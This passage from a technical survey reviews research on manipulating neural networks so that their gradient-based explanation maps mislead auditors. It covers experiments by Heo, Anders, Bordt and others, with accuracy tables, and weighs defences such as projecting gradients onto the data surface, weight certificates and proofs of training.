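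Experiments on manipulating models came before the theorem. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer who discovers that an income-prediction model relies on race and hides this from a regulator instead of fixing it. The regulator usually has neither the original model nor the training data, so it can't compare the manipulated model's explanation map with the original's.

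Heo and colleagues retrained three large ImageNet classifiers with an additional objective for the explanation. Some of the retrained models produced maps that highlighted the border of every image, while others swapped the explanations for an elephant and a fire engine. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, or by 1 point when any of the network's five best guesses counted as correct. Unlike an attack on a single image, the manipulation worked across the whole validation set, and it carried over to explanation methods that the retraining had not targeted. However, the gradient maps were computed at a late layer of the network, so these results are only indirect evidence about gradients with respect to the input pixels.

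Anders and colleagues manipulated the pixel maps themselves. They retrained classifiers to keep their outputs while producing a map in the shape of the number 42. On test images, the SSIM between the manipulated maps and this target was about 0.8. The cost in accuracy was small:

| Explanation targeted | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
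| Plain gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Gradient times input | 98.96% | 94.48% | 91.53% |
| IG | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |

They describe the change in accuracy as about 0.2%, but on CIFAR-10 these three manipulations lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. The theorem would allow the networks to give identical outputs on the data, but on CIFAR-10 the mean squared difference between their class probabilities was 0.007 to 0.009.

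According to the paper's main text, a single manipulated network misled all three gradient explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence that averages the maps of several explanation methods. Averaging can help when an attacker alters an image to fool one method, but if the supplier has changed the network, several methods may produce the same false map.

### Keeping only the directions along the data

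The theorem also suggests a defence. Outputs on the surface determine the slopes along it, so a supplier cannot change those slopes without changing predictions. Anders and colleagues therefore project the gradient onto the directions along the surface:

projected map = P(x) · ∇f(x)

The matrix P(x) removes the perpendicular part of the gradient at x. When two inputs are always equal, it replaces both derivatives with their average, so the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9) all become (½, ½).

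For plain gradients, the projected maps of two models that agree on the surface are exactly equal, provided that P is correct. Applying the projection to the manipulated credit model shows how much depends on this condition. Here the auditor has to estimate the tax rate to find the surface:

| Estimated tax rate | Gender | Income | Taxes | Gender's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 88% |
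| 40.1% | 0.90 | −0.78 | −0.31 | 45% |
| 41% | 0.90 | −8.48 | −3.47 | 7% |

An error of one percentage point is enough to hide the discrimination again, because a small part of a very large false gradient passes through the projection.

For images, the surface is much harder to find. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR-10 the neighbours were too different from the image, so they trained an autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them, and they found the directions along the surface from how the reconstruction changes with the code. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They justify the estimate mathematically only for an autoencoder that reconstructs every image perfectly, and describe the task as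 computationally demanding and challenging for ImageNet.

The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar, which suggests that the manipulation had mainly changed perpendicular slopes. Anders and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, retraining networks to manipulate the projected map directly. On Fashion-MNIST, projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, even when the retraining gave more than twice as much weight to the false map. Exact protection for IG would require the whole path from the baseline to stay on the surface, which it generally does not. Anders and colleagues instead use the projection at x for every point on the path, because this worked better in their experiments.

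Projection also changes what the map describes. The projected map shows how predictions vary among realistic inputs, not which of two interchangeable features the network uses. If x₁ is gender and x₂ is a perfect substitute for it, the map attributes the prediction equally to both, whichever one the network uses. Projection also does not remove kinks along the surface, so the map can still be vulnerable to input manipulation.

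### How much of an ordinary gradient lies along the data?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a map survives such a projection when nobody has manipulated the network. They generated digit images from a 10-dimensional code, so they knew the surface exactly, and divided the length of the projected map by the length of the original:

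| Map for images with 1,024 pixels | Share of length along the surface |
|---|---|
| Random vector | about 0.10 |
| Plain gradient, normal training | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input, normal training | 0.40 |
| Plain gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 |

Projection thus discards most of an unmanipulated network's gradient too. Adversarial training reduces the share discarded, and the example with two equal inputs suggests why. The projected gradient, (½, ½), is the shortest of all the gradients that fit the data. A short gradient limits how far an attacker can move the output with an input change of bounded ℓ2 norm, so training against such an attacker favours the projected gradient.

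Bordt and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce the problem without an attacker. They construct a task on which a very wide network with one hidden layer makes no errors, but its gradient lies along the surface for almost half of the inputs and is perpendicular to it for almost half.

They point out another difficulty in estimating the surface, which is that the best image generators need codes with nearly as many dimensions as the image has pixels. A surface estimated from such a generator would include almost every direction, so projection would remove almost nothing. They also stress that lying along the surface is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a random vector can lie along the surface without any connection to the network.

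### Certificates for the weights and proofs of training

The interval certificates from Wicker and colleagues can cover weight changes of up to 2.5%, but the group acknowledges that a network with a corrupted gradient always exists outside this range. In the credit model, the weight of income rises from 0.1 to 400.1, far beyond 2.5%, and the weight of taxes starts at zero, so a percentage limit allows it no change. The certificate must also be computed from a trusted network. If an auditor receives only the manipulated one, the certificate limits how much small weight changes can alter the false map.

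*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) gives a related bound on how far gradients move when ordinary retraining changes the weights. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, and it makes a simplifying assumption about the data. The bound could help a bank keep its explanations consistent across model updates, but it does not restrict a supplier who chooses the weights to deceive.

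Checking how the supplier trained the network could be more effective. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that model manipulation also affects explanations that score training examples instead of input features. It suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let the supplier prove it followed an agreed training procedure without having to reveal the data or the weights. For gradient maps, such a proof could rule out secret retraining, but it would not ensure that the agreed procedure yields a faithful map, since ordinary training can also produce perpendicular gradients.

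The same paper proposes checking whether the weights are at a local minimum of the training loss. This check would be less useful against the manipulation in the extension theorem. Two models that agree on all data have the same prediction loss, so if the original has reached the lowest possible value, the manipulated model has too. The check could still distinguish them if the training loss includes a penalty on large weights.

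Explanations that do not use gradients have a similar weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP score features by querying a model on artificial variations of an input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on these artificial inputs, so the explanation makes it look fair.

Recent work on model manipulation has mostly studied explanations other than input gradients. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks whose class activation maps falsely highlight the edges of an image, and proposes a map based on the full decision instead of a single class score. That would not solve the problem for input gradients, because the data also don't constrain the perpendicular slopes of the difference between two class scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes resistance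 to model manipulation as a criterion, but the four studies it lists under that criterion date from 2019 and 2020. There still appear to be no independent tests of the projection defence against a dishonest supplier, particularly on large photographs.
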